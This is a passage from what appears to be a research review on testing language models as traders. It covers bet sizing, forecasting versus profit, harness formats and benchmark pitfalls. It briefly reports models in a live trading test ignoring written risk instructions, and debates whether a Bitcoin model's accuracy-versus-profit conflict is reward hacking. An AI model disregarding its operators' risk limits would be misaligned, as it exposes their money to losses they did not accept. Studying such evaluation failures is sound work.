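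The growth of a half-Kelly account equals the log-score lead of the blended forecast, which helps the case for forecasting tests. A benchmark that recorded market prices could score the blend without running an account, and could estimate the best λ from resolved questions. But the score of the original forecast wouldn't show whether a model can size its bets to suit the forecast's reliability, as it must when it manages its own account. Grady and colleagues recount that Bill Benter, who bet on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model, used fractional Kelly partly because his estimates might be wrong.

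The formula assumes that errors are random. If a model is overconfident about one kind of event, a single fraction for all its bets will be too high for those events and too low for the rest. Metel got the best returns on horse races from a more elaborate method, robust optimisation, which sets stakes that work reasonably well across a range of plausible probabilities. It also wagered much less than standard Kelly.

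### Agreeing and disagreeing with the market

A forecast that equals the market price gives a trader no edge, so her Kelly stake is zero. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scored forecasting models for the 2024 US elections by the returns of an imaginary investor who traded on their probabilities. In the Senate races and across the full set of state contracts, the models mostly agreed with the market, so the investor staked little and earned close to nothing. In the presidential contracts, trading on any of the poll-based models against Kalshi, a US prediction exchange, would have lost money even before fees.

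A trader has to disagree with the price to make money, but she doesn't have to be more accurate than it. Gu and colleagues show this with a formula that splits expected profit into parts. For a yes-or-no contract and the Brier score, the trader buys 2(b − q) contracts, or bets against the event if this is negative. If her order doesn't move the price, her expected profit is

2(b − q)(p − q) = [(p − q)² − (p − b)²] + (b − q)².

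The part in square brackets is her lead over the market in expected Brier score. The last term measures how far her forecast is from the price, and it can't be negative. So a forecast that beats the market has a positive expected profit under this rule, as long as trading costs don't exceed the last term. Gu and colleagues call the rule "proper betting" and prove that, apart from trivial variations, no other rule guarantees this for a given score.

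The formula also shows how a bad forecast can make money. Suppose a trader says 90% when the truth is 60% and the price is 50 cents. Her expected Brier score is worse than the market's by 0.08, but the disagreement term is 0.16. She buys 0.8 of a contract for 40 cents and expects to make 8 cents. Although she is far too confident, she makes money on average because she is on the right side of the price. If she used the Kelly rule instead, she would stake 80% of her wealth and typically lose about a quarter of it with each bet.

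In tests on thousands of forecasts by AI models, Gu and colleagues found that proper betting was the only strategy that reliably turned accuracy into profit. They also ran an agent on Kalshi with real money for a month and report encouraging returns, but a month is a short trial and one member of the team works for Kalshi's research arm. The theory covers expected profit but not drawdowns or how to divide capital between bets, so it doesn't settle how a trader should run a whole account.

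*Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (Hubáček and Šír, 2020) argues that traders should train their models to make different mistakes from the market's, even if this makes the models somewhat less accurate. Suppose two contracts each cost 50 cents, and their true probabilities are 55% and 45%.

| Model | Forecasts | Average error | Trades | Expected profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
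| Bold | 70% and 30% | 15 points | Buys the first, bets against the second | +5 cents |
| Close to the market | 49% and 51% | 6 points | Bets against the first, buys the second | −5 cents |

The bold model is much less accurate but makes money on both contracts. It can do so because whoever sets the prices must quote one for every contract, while the trader chooses which to buy and which to bet against. Hubáček and Šír mostly leave the gap between buying and selling prices out of their calculations, though, and a gap of a few cents would wipe out profits of this size.

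An average Brier score counts every question equally, but a trader's profit comes mainly from the questions on which she disagrees with the market. A model could therefore lead a leaderboard by copying the market price on most questions and still lose money on the few where its forecast differed.

### Right about direction, wrong about size

The price of a prediction-market contract fixes how much a trader can win or lose, so she needs only a probability to choose a stake. With shares and cryptocurrencies, the gain or loss depends on how far the price moves. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time about whether a price will rise or fall, but gains 1% when it is right and loses 2% when it is wrong. Its average result is 0.6 × 1% − 0.4 × 2% = −0.2% per trade, and it would have to be right two-thirds of the time to break even. A model that was right only 40% of the time, but gained 3% when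 right and lost 1% when wrong, would make an average of 0.6% per trade.

Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, found a similar conflict in a language model they trained to trade Bitcoin. The model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, is very small by current standards. Each day it received prices, trading volume and technical indicators (statistics that traders calculate from past prices), and classified the next day's market as bullish, bearish or in "consolidation" (roughly flat).

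Jang and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first trained it on past data to give the correct label. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. They also rewarded answers in the right format and discouraged the model from drifting too far from the first-stage model.

The trained model classified days significantly more accurately than the same model without training, but it earned a lower cumulative return in a trading simulation. Jang and colleagues attribute the lower return to the training reward, which did not account for risk or the size of price moves. A model that correctly predicted four days with moves of 1% and missed a fall of 8% would be 80% accurate and could still lose about 4%.

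*The Losing Winner* describes this as both "objective mismatch" and "reward hacking". The first term fits better, because reward hacking usually means that a model has found an unintended way to score, whereas this model did what it was rewarded for. The explanation is plausible, but a few large price moves can decide the return on a single asset, so luck may account for some of the difference. The result is good evidence that accuracy and profit can move in opposite directions, but only weak evidence of how often they do.

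A model trained to forecast can still trade profitably, at least in simulation. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on prediction-market questions. It matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, and its probabilities became much better calibrated, meaning that events it called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. In simulated trading on Polymarket, its bets would have returned over 10%. Its probabilities were for the same events that its contracts paid out on, whereas the Bitcoin model's labels left out the size of the price move. The simulation may not include all the costs of real trading.

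### What happened in the M6 competition

The M6 competition tested forecasting and investing side by side. Its organisers, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, report the results in *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023). The competition ran for twelve four-week rounds from March 2022 and covered 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds. In each round, teams estimated the probability that each asset's return would rank in each fifth of the 100 assets. They also chose a portfolio, in which they could bet on prices falling as well as rising.

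The organisers scored the forecasts with a variant of the Brier score for ordered categories, and the portfolios by the ratio of return to risk, a Sharpe ratio that ignores the risk-free rate. The simple benchmark for forecasting gave each fifth a 20% chance, and the one for investing held equal amounts of all 100 assets.

Of the 163 teams that competed for the whole year, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark and 47 beat the investment benchmark. Only 11 beat both, about as many as we would expect if the two results were independent (38 × 47 / 163 ≈ 11). Among the 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts, the correlation between the two scores was 0.04.

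Makridakis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 between forecasting and investment performance among the top fifth of teams by combined rank, but it fell to 0.12 for the top 5%. Selecting teams by a combination of two scores can create or hide a correlation between them, so the figure for all 138 teams is more reliable. When the organisers instead selected the best forecasters or the best investors, the correlation was close to zero or negative.

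This is partly because many teams didn't use their forecasts to invest. M6 offered separate prizes for forecasting and investing, so a team could concentrate on one and neglect the other. Even the 15 best investors didn't put more money into the assets they forecast more accurately. The organisers also worked backwards from each portfolio to the forecasts that would have justified it, and these had an average correlation of only 0.32 with the team's submitted forecasts. Another 39 teams submitted forecasts and portfolios at the start and never updated them.

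The forecasts also gave the teams little useful information. No team that beat both benchmarks improved on the equal-probability forecast by more than 2.2%. Even the 38 teams that beat the forecasting benchmark were overconfident, in that outcomes to which they gave high probabilities happened less often than they had stated. Makridakis and colleagues conclude that teams took much more risk than their accuracy justified, which is the same mistake as betting full Kelly on a noisy estimate.

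To test whether the forecasts could have earned more, the organisers used them to build new portfolios, along with a model of how risky the assets were and how they moved together. For the ten best forecasters, the average ratio of return to risk rose from 0.23 to 0.87. The median rose only from 0.37 to 0.50, so a few teams account for much of the improvement. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) likewise reports that explicit rules for choosing and sizing trades improved results when the forecaster stayed the same.

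The same method made bad forecasts more costly. The organisers sorted the submissions by how well their forecasts matched later returns.

| Submissions, by forecast quality | Median return-to-risk ratio, team's own portfolio | Median ratio, rebuilt portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Worst fifth | −1.4 | −3.2 |
| Middle fifth | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best fifth | 2.5 | 3.3 |

Forecasts clearly mattered more once a consistent method turned them into portfolios. But nobody could have known in advance which fifth a submission would fall into. Teams with poor forecasts did better by partly ignoring them. The organisers suspect that luck also helped the winning investors. When they rebuilt the portfolios of the ten best investors from those teams' own forecasts, the average ratio fell from 2.05 to 0.65 and the median from 1.15 to slightly below zero.

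## Experiments that fix the information and vary the decision

When the M6 organisers rebuilt teams' portfolios from the teams' own forecasts, the results changed even though the forecasts were the same. Several experiments with language models also hold the information fixed. Researchers save a set of forecasts, or the evidence behind them, and give identical copies to several trading policies. The policies can then differ only in which trades they select, how much they stake and when they sell.

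Without this control, differences in information can hide differences in decisions. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved the results that four web search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions in September 2026. Changing only the search service moved Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the scores of four models that read the same service's results were only 0.027 apart. When every model searches for itself, part of the ranking may therefore reflect the search results.

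Fixing the forecasts is a stricter control than fixing the evidence. Two models given the same evidence can make different forecasts, so one may trade better because its forecasts are better.

### One set of forecasts, five trading rules

Raven-Agent trades on Polymarket. A language model estimates the probabilities, and ordinary code chooses the trades and their sizes. *Beyond Forecasting* replays an archive of Raven-Agent's live decisions under five trading rules, all with the same markets, dates, prices and probabilities. Under every rule, the replay holds each contract until it settles, or values it at the market price on a fixed date if it hasn't settled by then.

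| Rule | Trades | Total stake | Profit | Return on stake | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with a positive edge | 58 | $580 | −$62 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Same trades, stakes proportional to edge | 58 | $580 | −$322 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 on edges above five percentage points | 48 | $480 | −$45 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on trades that pass all the filters | 42 | $420 | −$20 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
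| Same 42 trades, quarter-Kelly stakes | 42 | $820 | +$131 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

The first two rules make the same trades with the same total stake, yet the second loses five times as much. A large edge can mean that either the market or the model is wrong. In one archived forecast, the model gave an 82% chance that oil would not reach $100 by the end of March, while the market price implied 34.6%. Stakes proportional to edge put the most money on disagreements like this one. The archived forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, so it isn't surprising that the largest disagreements were expensive.

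The filters reject trades when the market data is out of date, the model's confidence is low, the market is thin or the account already has too much money on one event. The 16 trades they removed, at $10 each, had lost a total of $42, or 26% of the money staked.

The profit in the last row is harder to explain. Kelly stakes also grow with the edge, so one might expect them to fail as edge-proportional stakes did. *Beyond Forecasting* suggests that they succeeded because the filters had already removed the worst forecasts. This is plausible, but the replay did not test Kelly stakes on all 58 trades or edge-proportional stakes on the filtered 42, so it can't separate the effect of the filters from that of the formula. Limits on the size of each bet may also have helped. A quarter-Kelly stake on the oil forecast would have been 18% of the bankroll, whereas the system's stakes averaged about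 $20 on a bankroll of roughly $1,000.

The intervals in the table come from a bootstrap, which resamples the trades thousands of times and records how much the return varies. The return with quarter-Kelly stakes also stayed positive, between 12.7% and 19.0%, when the team left out any single trade. But this bootstrap treats trades as independent, and contracts on related events, such as the price of oil in one month, tend to win or lose together. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, found that intervals calculated from individual positions were about 2.5 times too narrow in their data on cryptocurrency trading. If the same were true here, the intervals for both results that look significant in the table would include zero.

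The team that built Raven-Agent also ran the replay, and it could match only 18 of the decisions to real fills. It later added 90 trades from an earlier version of the system. With flat stakes, the combined 132 trades returned 5.9% (interval −4.5% to +16.1%). The team did not compare stake sizes on the larger sample because the two versions had very different bankrolls, so the evidence for quarter-Kelly stakes is still only 42 trades.

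### Tomorrow's news and too much leverage

Raven-Agent's forecasts were poor, but the investment firm Elm Wealth has tested what happens when traders get unusually good information. *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (Bell, Haghani and White, 2026) describes the firm's Crystal Ball game, in which players see the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, with any mention of market moves blacked out. They can bet on a rise or a fall in the S&P 500 and in 30-year Treasury bonds, using borrowed money if they want. Each game starts with $1 million and has 15 trading days, one from each year from 2008 to 2022.

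Four models played ten games each. Bell and colleagues told them to act as a typical middle-aged, wealthy American whose entire financial wealth was the starting money. On average, Claude and ChatGPT made money, while Grok and Gemini lost money.

Grok's average daily return was 4.46%, and its Sharpe ratio was 0.12 per day, yet it ended with an average of $968,181. Its stock positions averaged 11.9 times its wealth, so a 1% move against it cost it about 12% of its wealth. Compound growth is roughly the average return minus half the variance, which for Grok was 4.5% − 6.1% = −1.6% a day. If it had made the same bets at 40% of the size, the average return would have been 1.8% and half the variance 1.0%, giving growth of about 0.8% a day. Bell and colleagues calculate that Grok would then have finished with $1.27 million on average. This calculation isolates the effect of bet size because it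 leaves Grok's guesses about direction unchanged.

All four models took too much risk by the standard of Merton's formula. Under this formula, the standard deviation of a portfolio's returns should equal its Sharpe ratio divided by the investor's risk aversion. For a Sharpe ratio of 0.3, about the best of the four, and a risk aversion between 2 and 4, the right standard deviation is 7.5% to 15% a day. The models' standard deviations ranged from 19% to 39%.

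Fifteen days are too few to establish that Grok had any edge. The standard error of its Sharpe ratio is about 0.26, and replaying the same days ten times adds little information. This uncertainty doesn't justify the size of its bets, since a trader without an edge should not bet at all.

The models could explain how to size a bet. When Bell and colleagues asked them about betting on a biased coin, all four gave excellent answers based on the Kelly rule. Grady and colleagues found the same gap between explaining the rule and applying it in KellyBench, where nearly every model discussed Kelly stakes but many then placed flat or improvised ones.

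Bell and colleagues also told stronger versions of the models to "read" their book on investment sizing before playing. This is the game's most direct test of sizing because the front pages were the same and the models' accuracy barely changed.

| Model | Correct direction | Average stock bet, as a multiple of wealth | Daily standard deviation | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.9% | 5.2 | 19.5% | $3.34 million |
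| After the book | 65.3% | 1.7 | 4.8% | $1.37 million |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 62.6% | 6.1 | 27.0% | $2.76 million |
| After the book | 61.5% | 1.1 | 4.1% | $1.20 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 14.6 | 53.3% | $0.53 million |
| After the book | 57.9% | 3.3 | 9.9% | $1.30 million |

Gemini went from losing almost half its money to making a 30% profit, and it overtook GPT-5. Claude lost most of its profit, and its sizing got worse by the book's formula. Given its Sharpe ratio of 0.47 after the book, its daily standard deviation should have been 12% to 24%, but it was 4.8%. Before the book, its daily standard deviation of 19.5% had been within the right range, though Claude couldn't have known in advance how accurate it would be.

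The trading days all fall before the models' training data ended, so a model that recognised a front page might have remembered what the market did next. Bell and colleagues told the models not to use market data and monitored the reasoning of all but Grok. Remembered prices could still have made the models look better at predicting direction, so the game is more informative about sizing than about forecasting.

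### Freedom to choose the stake

A model playing a slot machine has nothing to forecast. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six older, mostly small models $100 to play one that paid three times the stake 30% of the time. Each bet lost 10% on average, so the best policy was not to play. Depending on the model, they went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games when every bet had to be $10, and in 5% to 72% when they could bet anything from $5 to $100.

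Larger bets alone could explain this, so Lee and colleagues ran a second comparison with equal maximum bets. Models had to bet the maximum in every round of one group of games, and could bet any amount up to it in the other. The average bankruptcy rate of the three models in this comparison was still 7 to 45 percentage points higher when they could choose the amount.

The freedom to choose a new stake after a loss seems to matter most. Llama-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 2% of games with a fixed stake of $70, 5% when it chose a stake once and had to keep it, and 85% when it could choose again every round. Part of this gap is because the model often refused to bet when the stake was fixed. These bankruptcy rates probably don't apply to current models, but the experiment reveals a weakness that a test with a single bet would miss. A trading agent also has to choose a new position size after every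 loss.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) shows models betting differently on similar forecasts, although the study did not fix the forecasts. Four models predicted all 104 matches of the tournament and could bet up to $100 of imaginary money on each. They agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and their Brier scores were close. Yet their returns on the money they staked ranged from −18.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 to +10.3% for Grok.

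The models backed different outcomes as well as staking different amounts. Claude bet against the market's favourite in 58% of its bets, and Grok in 5%. Claude also tended to stake more when it was less confident. That can be reasonable, because an outsider at generous odds may be a better bet than a likely winner at poor odds. In this tournament, however, favourites won more often than their odds implied, and betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, a return of about 10%. The results therefore can't settle whether Claude's policy was bad or unlucky, but they show that models with nearly the same forecasts can place very different bets.

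### The same analysts, different portfolios

In *OpenPM*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the design to stocks. Six language-model "analysts" each scored up to 50 heavily traded US stocks on one kind of information, such as news, company filings or price patterns. Cai and colleagues saved these scores and gave identical copies to five models, which each built a $1 million portfolio. Software limited every portfolio to 20 stocks, with no more than 10% in any one. The models bought their stocks on 2 March 2026 and held them until 1 May.

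The comparison portfolio held equal amounts of the 20 stocks with the best combined scores. The table gives average returns over three sets of scores from each analyst model, with 50 candidate stocks.

| Portfolio built by | Return, GPT-5 analysts | Return, DeepSeek-V3.2 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8.3% | 1.1% |
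| GPT-4o-mini | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Equal amounts | 7.2% | 8.0% |

Four of the five models beat equal weighting with the GPT-5 scores, but none did with the DeepSeek scores. Cai and colleagues conclude that a model can add value by choosing the weights, but only if the evidence is good, and that the analysts matter more than the model that builds the portfolio.

However, a single stock accounts for much of this pattern. In one run with the GPT-5 scores, GPT-5 put 8.5% of its money in Intel and made $104,000 on it, out of a total profit of $110,000. The shares must have more than doubled. GPT-4o-mini was given the same scores but didn't buy Intel, and it made only $3,000. In another run it bought Intel and returned 13.1%.

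Intel probably explains the equal-weight results too. An equal-weight portfolio with 5% in Intel would have gained about six percentage points from that stock alone. The DeepSeek analysts ranked Intel seventh, high enough for the equal-weight portfolio to include it. GPT-5, working from the same scores, didn't buy Intel and made 3.1%. The experiment controls the evidence well, but all its portfolios cover the same two months, so repeating it with new analyst scores doesn't show how the models would do in a different market.

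The ranking also changed when the models could trade every day. In single runs with DeepSeek analysts, Claude Opus 4.7 made 13.7% and GPT-5 made 4.2%, the lowest of the five. With the same analysts, GPT-5 had been the best when it could buy only once.

### When to sell

Tao and colleagues used their saved evidence to compare two ways of exiting the same trades. Four models forecast each question about every two days until shortly before the event. Whenever a forecast differed from the market price by more than five percentage points, a fixed rule bought $1 of the side the model favoured. One version of the rule sold at the next forecast date, and the other held the contract until it settled.

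| Model | Trades | Profit per dollar, sold at next date | Profit per dollar, held to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 231 | −13.8¢ (−23.4 to −2.5) | −5.7¢ (−28.7 to +19.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 278 | −12.4¢ (−20.7 to −3.6) | −3.7¢ (−23.7 to +18.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 214 | −12.7¢ (−23.2 to −0.4) | −3.8¢ (−28.4 to +25.2) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 224 | −10.9¢ (−20.8 to +0.8) | −5.4¢ (−28.1 to +20.4) |

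Selling early lost more for every model. Tao and colleagues attribute the early losses to prices moving away from a model's estimate when the two differ. Trading costs probably account for much of the difference between the two exits, which is 5.5 to 8.9 cents. At a price of 50 cents, the simulated fee is 3.5 cents per dollar staked, and selling early incurs it twice, along with half the gap between buying and selling prices each time.

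Holding has a better average return, but that average is much less certain. A contract settles at either zero or a dollar, so the 95% intervals in the last column (in brackets) are about twice as wide as those for early sales. The intervals for holding include both substantial profits and losses larger than those from selling early.

Tao and colleagues also let Gemini choose its own trades and exits while it could see the market price. It lost 5.4 cents per dollar, with an interval from −26.4 to +19.1. That is better than the early sales and slightly worse than holding, but neither difference is clear. Seeing the price also moved Gemini's forecasts about halfway towards the market, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its exits.

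Barton and colleagues found a case in which selling by a fixed rule helped. They run a platform on which users' agents trade cryptocurrency futures, mostly with simulated money. For 6,400 completed positions, they replaced the agent's exit with a rule that closed the position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. This improved the average result by 39 basis points per position (interval 21 to 57). About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations, in which the exchange closes a position because the trader's losses have used up the money backing it.

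The futures agents traded with borrowed money, usually at five times their own stake regardless of the asset's volatility, so an early exit could prevent a very large loss. In ForecastGym, a trade could never lose more than its stake plus fees, and an early exit mostly added costs. An exit rule that works well in one of these markets could therefore do badly in the other.

### Would a fixed rule replace the model's own sizing?

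In these experiments, varying the decision changed the size of a loss more often than it turned the loss into a reliable profit. None of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tried was profitable, and the gain from Raven-Agent's quarter-Kelly stakes is uncertain. The evidence that models bet too much is stronger, because it doesn't depend on showing that they have an edge.

If software sets the stakes and the model can't override it, there is no need to test how the model would have sized its own trades. Raven-Agent uses this design, partly because models in Prediction Arena, a live trading test, often ignored written advice about risk but could not break limits in the code.

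The rule would still need to be tested with the forecasts it will receive. Gu and colleagues give an example in which a forecast has a better expected Brier score than the market, but a trader who buys the outcome with the largest edge loses half her stake on average. They also found that models make different kinds of forecasting errors and are suited to different betting rules. A benchmark that applied one rule to every model would therefore favour the models whose errors suited that rule.

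A fixed rule may also depend on model judgements other than probabilities. One of Raven-Agent's filters rejects trades when the model reports low confidence. If the model reported high confidence in its worst forecasts, they would pass this filter, and the Kelly formula would then assign large stakes to any that were far from the market price.

A benchmark that lets a model place its own orders still has to test the model's sizing, and it can do this directly by asking for a probability with each order. The organisers can then run a second account that applies a rule, chosen in advance, to the same probabilities. The difference between the two accounts estimates how much the model's decisions gained or lost. Ding and colleagues have published the forecasts, stakes and odds needed to make this comparison for the World Cup matches. If the rule's account did better over enough independent periods,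 the operator would have good reason to take sizing away from the model.

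## Action formats: signals, target weights, orders and code

A benchmark's action format is the form in which the model must output its decisions. The model can size its own trades only if this format lets it specify a size.

| Format | Example | What it tests | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | "Buy" | Choosing a direction and a moment | How much the model would have bought |
| Target weights | 10% in this stock, 90% in cash | Dividing an account between assets | The trades needed to get there |
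| Order | Buy 13 shares at $300 or less | Choosing a size and a price | Settings that the software controls, such as borrowing |
| Tool calls | Look up the balance, send an order, read the reply | Finding information and correcting mistakes | Whether a loss came from bad trading or bad use of the tools |
| Multi-part option position | Buy one option and sell another | Matching a payoff to a forecast | Whether all the parts can trade together |
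| Code | A program that trades by a written rule | Designing a rule in advance | How the model would react to events as they happen |

With signals, the harness must choose the amount. In *FinEvo* (2026), a market simulation with many agents, every "buy" or "sell" becomes an order for the same fixed quantity, so a model can't act differently on a slight preference and a strong one. A longer menu of actions can change how an agent trades. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) compares currency-trading agents that could choose from three actions or from ten. With ten, the agents earned a higher return but traded more and had a lower Sharpe ratio. They were not language models, so this is only weak evidence of how a longer menu would affect one.

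Some tests let the model adjust a size that software has already calculated. *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (2026) tests models on splitting one large order into small pieces. Software spreads the order evenly over time, and each minute the model picks one of five levels, from much less than the even amount to much more. It may not state a quantity. Because the total amount to trade is fixed in advance, the test isolates timing.

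Even a full order may leave out an important decision, such as how much to borrow. On the cryptocurrency platform that Barton and colleagues run, a slider set that amount for the agents.

When the model makes a tool call, the harness runs the function and returns the result, and the model can then make another call. The trading agent in *LiveMACE* (2026) can use tools to study prices and its own portfolio before it recommends opening, closing or holding a position.

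An option is a right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a set date, and traders often combine several. Suppose a model pays $12 for the right to buy a share at $300, and receives $5 for selling someone else the right to buy one at $320. The pair costs $7, which is the most the model can lose, and it gains $13 if the share ends above $320. If only the sale goes through, the model has $5 and owes the buyer the full amount by which the share ends above $320, which has no limit. Prediction markets have a similar problem. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), a test of trading programs for Polymarket, stresses that a trader who sees "yes" and "no" on offer for less than a dollar in total may manage to buy only one of them, which leaves her with an ordinary bet instead of a certain profit.

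### Three readings of "10% in this stock"

Suppose an account is worth $100,000, including 20 shares of a stock at $300 each (6% of the account), and the model outputs "10% in this stock". The table shows what the harness would buy under different formats, ignoring fees.

| Model's output | Harness's rule | Shares bought | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target weight of 10% | Bring the position to 10% of the account | 13 | 33 shares, 9.9% |
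| Order to buy 10% of equity | Spend 10% of the account | 33 | 53 shares, 15.9% |
| "Buy" | Buy 10 shares each time | 10 | 30 shares, 9.0% |
| "Buy" | Spend all the cash | 313 | 333 shares, 99.9% |

If the intended final position was 10%, the order to buy shares worth 10% of equity makes the position more than 50% too large. If the model's assessment doesn't change and it gives the same output the next day at the same price, the target weight leads to no trade, but the order buys another 33 shares and raises the position to 25.8%.

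Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, gives agents three commands, and a percentage means something different in each. For a purchase it is a fraction of the account's value, for a sale it is a fraction of the existing holding, and in the third command it is the holding's target weight. An agent that holds 20 shares and sells 10% therefore sells only 2 shares. Another benchmark, *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), requires each order to contain either a target weight or a number of shares, but not both.

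A target weight still has to be converted into an order. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You et al., 2026), a survey of 185 studies, calls confusing target weights with executable orders a critical failure mode. A test that assumes the account reaches the model's target weights leaves out the time, cost and uncertainty of trading. Suppose the harness in our example calculates the order for the 13 shares at $300 after the close, but the stock opens the next morning at $330. Buying all 13 shares then brings the position to 10.8% of the account. If only 5 are available, the position comes to 8.2%.

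Xia and colleagues want agents to produce orders with a side, a size, a price limit and a time limit. They also want the harness to report to the agent when the market rejects an order, fills only part of it or doesn't respond in time. Of the 80 studies in the survey that tested an agent's trades in a market or simulation, 47 reported how decisions became trades. For the other 33, a reader can't tell which row of the table applies.

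Target weights can still be a reasonable format. Yu and colleagues chose them for LiveTradeBench to focus on how a model divides its money, and they acknowledge that the format leaves out the details of execution. Those details may matter little for a small account in heavily traded stocks, but the results are not evidence that the model can place orders.

### When the harness can't use the reply

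Models sometimes send replies that the harness can't read, or order stocks that don't exist. Wang's benchmark records an unreadable reply and leaves the portfolio unchanged, and it skips any order for an unknown stock. This default is common and sensible, but its effect depends on what the account holds. A failed reply leaves a fully invested account exposed to market losses, even if the model was trying to sell, while an account in cash stays safe.

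"Hold" can mean that the model chose to wait, that the market was closed, or that the harness couldn't read the answer. The instructions in *LiveMACE* tell the agent to recommend "hold" in the first two cases. If the harness also records "hold" in the third, readers can't tell from the trading record whether the model chose to wait or its answer was unreadable. *From Knowing to Doing* reports separate rates for unreadable replies and decisions not to trade.

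*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how many failed replies a default can hide. In the system it describes, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores company news and the state of the economy, and fixed rules turn the scores into a portfolio. If the harness can't read a reply, it substitutes a score from a word list or a formula. Replies about companies had a limit of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the failure rate was highest, at 27.7%, for the companies with the most headlines.

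From March to August 2026, the system's simulated account returned 34.5%, against 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. But the system used the substitute scores throughout, so this return isn't evidence about the language model, Claude. Jia and colleagues disclose this prominently, and the system now logs whether each score came from the model or the substitute.

Shorter replies are easier to read but may not contain the same decision. When Jia and colleagues asked for company scores without explanations, fewer replies failed. When they shortened the format for replies about the economy, the model's recommendation changed much more often than when they repeated the original prompt. Researchers who change a benchmark's format to reduce errors should therefore check whether the decisions have changed too.

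Many harnesses retry after a failure. Asking the model again doesn't change the account, but it gives the model another chance, so a fair comparison needs the same number of attempts for every model. Resending an order is more dangerous because the first one may have gone through. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) describes a broker-connected trading system that treats an order without a reply as unresolved and checks the broker's records for it before sending anything else. In the example above, a second order to buy 10% of equity would take the position to 25.8%. Even a target weight isn't safe to repeat if the harness's records still show 20 shares. The harness would buy another 13 and end up with 46, or 13.8% of equity.

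A model that does nothing can also look like a careful trader. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, tested five models in simulated markets with realistic and idealised trading conditions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose to hold while owning nothing in 358 of 360 results. It had no losses, and harsher trading conditions barely affected it. But it missed gains, since every simulated price ended higher than it began, and the five models averaged a 16.4% return under idealised conditions. Xue recommends reporting how much each model trades, so that readers don't mistake inaction for skill. *LiveOption* (2026), a test of option trading, reports a similar case. Models that no longer saw the "Greeks", which measure how an option's price responds to changes such as a move in the share price, had smaller drawdowns because they traded less, not because they managed risk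 better.

### AlphaForgeBench and the case for written strategies

In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) argue that direct trading decisions are too unstable for ranking models. They asked six models to trade Bitcoin once a day through 2025. Each prompt contained recent prices and technical indicators, and the model answered "buy", "hold" or "sell". "Buy" put all the available cash into Bitcoin, "sell" sold everything, and trading was free. Each model traded the year five times at temperature 0, which is meant to make its answers repeatable, and five times at 0.7, which adds randomness.

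| Model | Days on which two runs chose the same action, temperature 0 | Same, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 71% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36–48% | 32–41% |

The figures are averages over pairs of runs, except Gemini 3 Pro's, which are ranges. Returns also varied widely between runs at temperature 0, from about −20% to +5% for GPT-5.2 and from −30% to +10% for Claude. One of Gemini 3 Pro's runs lost nearly half its money while others roughly broke even.

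Zhang and colleagues also say that models tend to buy one day and sell the next, even when the prompt lists past actions or sets a minimum holding period. They offer several explanations. A model has no memory of its last trade beyond what the prompt contains. Prices change gradually, but the answer has to be one of three words, so a tiny change in an indicator can turn "hold" into "sell". The model also picks the most reasonable label for today instead of planning for the whole year.

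The evidence that runs differ is convincing, and Xue's results agree with it. Among 360 pairs of runs by the four models that traded, no pair made the same decisions at all 24 steps. Trading conditions differed within each pair, but most pairs had already diverged at the first reply, when the prompts were still identical.

The agreement rates in the table are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 held on about 80% of days, and two runs that each held on a random 80% of days and split the rest equally between buying and selling would agree 66% of the time by chance. Two runs can also agree on most actions while having different positions. Suppose one run buys Bitcoin on the first day of a 30-day month, the other stays in cash, and both then hold for 29 days. Their actions agree on 29 of the 30 days, but only the first run owns Bitcoin during the month.

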